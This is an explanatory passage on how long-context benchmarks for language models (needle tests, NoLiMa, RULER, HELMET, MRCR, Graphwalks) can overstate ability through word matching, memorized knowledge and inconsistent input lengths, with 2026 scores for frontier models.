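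There are two defensible ways to set the length of a test. Giving every model the same text is fairer to someone choosing a model for a particular document, although some models use less of their window. Filling every window to the same number of tokens tests each model's claimed limit, but the models receive different texts. The problem arises when a table mixes both methods under the same "128K" heading.

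### Finding the needle by matching words

Unlike the film reviews in the Long Range Arena, the needle test requires a model to use distant text. Its weakness is that the required operation is so simple. In RULER's basic version, the text contains a sentence about "the special magic number for long-context" and the question uses the same phrase, so a model can find the sentence by matching words. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) adds that the needle stands out because it has nothing to do with the text around it.

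Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, removed the words that the question and the planted sentence share in ordinary needle tests. For example, the model might read that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House and be asked which character has been to Dresden. It has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and make the connection while reading. GPT-4o scored 99.3% when the text was very short, so it had the necessary knowledge, but it scored only 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 scored 64.7% at 128,000 tokens. When the question repeated words from the planted sentence, the task became easy again even in long texts. This control is the best evidence that word matching, rather than general skill at long inputs, explains the perfect scores on ordinary needle tests.

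Small open models do much worse. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. The paper's method, which only changes how the model handles positions while reading, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 4,000 tokens to 56.5%, so the model must have known the geography behind at least some of the questions it had failed.

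Word matching is only one reason ordinary needle tests are too optimistic. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as their inputs grew longer, even on simple tasks. Chroma, a database company, has an interest in this result because it sells software that selects passages to keep prompts short, but *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) has the same finding in its title.

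### What the models already know

Every model here is pretrained, and its training text may include the books, articles and even the answers in a test. Suppose a model can answer a share $k$ of the questions without the document, and answers a share $r$ of the rest by reading it. Its score is

$$k + (1-k)\,r.$$

Suppose a model can answer 40% of a test's questions without the document. If it scores 70% with the document, it is using the document to answer only half of the remaining questions. If its score falls to 40% on longer inputs, it is no longer getting anything from the document, although 40% may look like partial success. Asking the same questions without the document and reporting that score too would make this clear.

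Hsieh and colleagues tested Yi-34B on RULER's question-answering tasks with and without the passages. As they added more irrelevant passages, its score fell toward the one it got with no passages, and its wrong answers sometimes matched those it gave from memory. On a task that asks for the most common words in a list, a Mistral model answered "the", "an" and "a", which are common in English but were not the most common words in the list. *LV-Eval* (2024) also found that leaked knowledge biases long-context scores.

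Test designers guard against memorization in several ways. ∞Bench replaces the names in its novels. Modarressi and colleagues cut books into snippets and shuffled them, so that having memorized a book does not help. Yen and colleagues replaced labels such as "location" with arbitrary numbers in tasks where models learn to classify from examples. RULER mostly uses random numbers and words, which no model can have memorized, but this makes it less realistic. LongBench and L-Eval are more vulnerable because they reuse public datasets that had been online for years. A model with a later training cutoff may do better on them because its training data contains more copies of the text.

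The effects of pretraining and architecture are also hard to separate here. Hsieh and colleagues report that two non-Transformer models, RWKV and Mamba, lag far behind Llama 2 7B on RULER. But the Mamba model has 2.8 billion parameters, less than half as many as Llama, and was trained on different data. Their comparison of three Yi models is much cleaner because all three were trained on the same mix of data and had the same training length. The model with 34 billion parameters clearly beat the one with six billion. Since size alone makes such a difference, the results for Mamba do not show that its architecture caused its lower scores.

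### Tests of frontier models in 2026

The current leading models are mostly scored on two newer tests. In MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), the model receives a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, such as asking for a poem about tapirs, and it has to reproduce one particular answer, such as the third. The hard version has eight such requests, all worded the same, so the model can't find the right answer just by matching words. In Graphwalks, the prompt lists the links of a large network, and the model has to find which points it can reach in a given number of steps. This requires combining links from different parts of the list.

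The MRCR scores below come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a personal survey from March. The Graphwalks scores are as of May and come from *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, an LLM Stats page that gathers published results.

| Test | Model | Input length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, eight requests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| MRCR v2, eight requests | GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
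| MRCR v2, eight requests | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% |
| Graphwalks | Claude Mythos Preview | Over 128,000 | 80.0% |
| Graphwalks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Over 128,000 | 61.5% |
| Graphwalks | GPT-5.5 | Over 128,000 | 45.4% |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since, so these numbers are current only to spring 2026. Developers' choices of tests overlap more than they did in Yen and colleagues' survey, but the input lengths they report still differ. GPT-5.2 scored 98.2% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and its window ended at 256,000, so its results don't show its weakness at greater lengths. LLM Stats' *MRCR v2 (8-needle)* lists Opus 4.6 at 93.0%, not 76%. The higher score probably comes from shorter inputs, but the list has only one score per model. All eight of its scores were reported by the models' developers.

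Academic papers mostly use other tests. The October and November 2026 studies mentioned above use NoLiMa, RULER or the original LongBench on small open models, so their results can't be compared with the frontier scores. New collections also keep appearing, including *LongBench Pro* in January 2026 and *ATLAS* in May 2026.

The problem seems partly solved. RULER and HELMET are public harnesses, which are shared code that builds the prompts, runs the models and scores the answers. Anyone can now use them to give many models the same text at the same length with the same instructions, which none of the efficient-Transformer papers of 2020 could do. Yen and colleagues say that HELMET ranks leading models more consistently than the older tests. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they had no true ranking to compare with and relied on the expectation that larger models do better.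 A test chosen because it confirms this expectation is less likely to reveal an exception. Harnesses also only help when people run them unchanged, and the two RULER results for Gemini show that even the original scripts don't guarantee the same score.

The word "harness" now also means the software that decides what an AI agent keeps in its prompt during a long job. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) tests such software on long-context reasoning. When the prompt grows too long, the software usually replaces older material with a summary, which is called compaction. Epoch AI runs a test in which models play a card game repeatedly and can learn from earlier rounds. Most models in this test compact at 250,000 tokens, but Anthropic's Fable models compact at 90% of their advertised window, which would be 900,000 tokens for a million-token window. A difference in score between a Fable model and GPT-5.6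 Sol could therefore come from the models or from how much of the earlier games each still had in its prompt.
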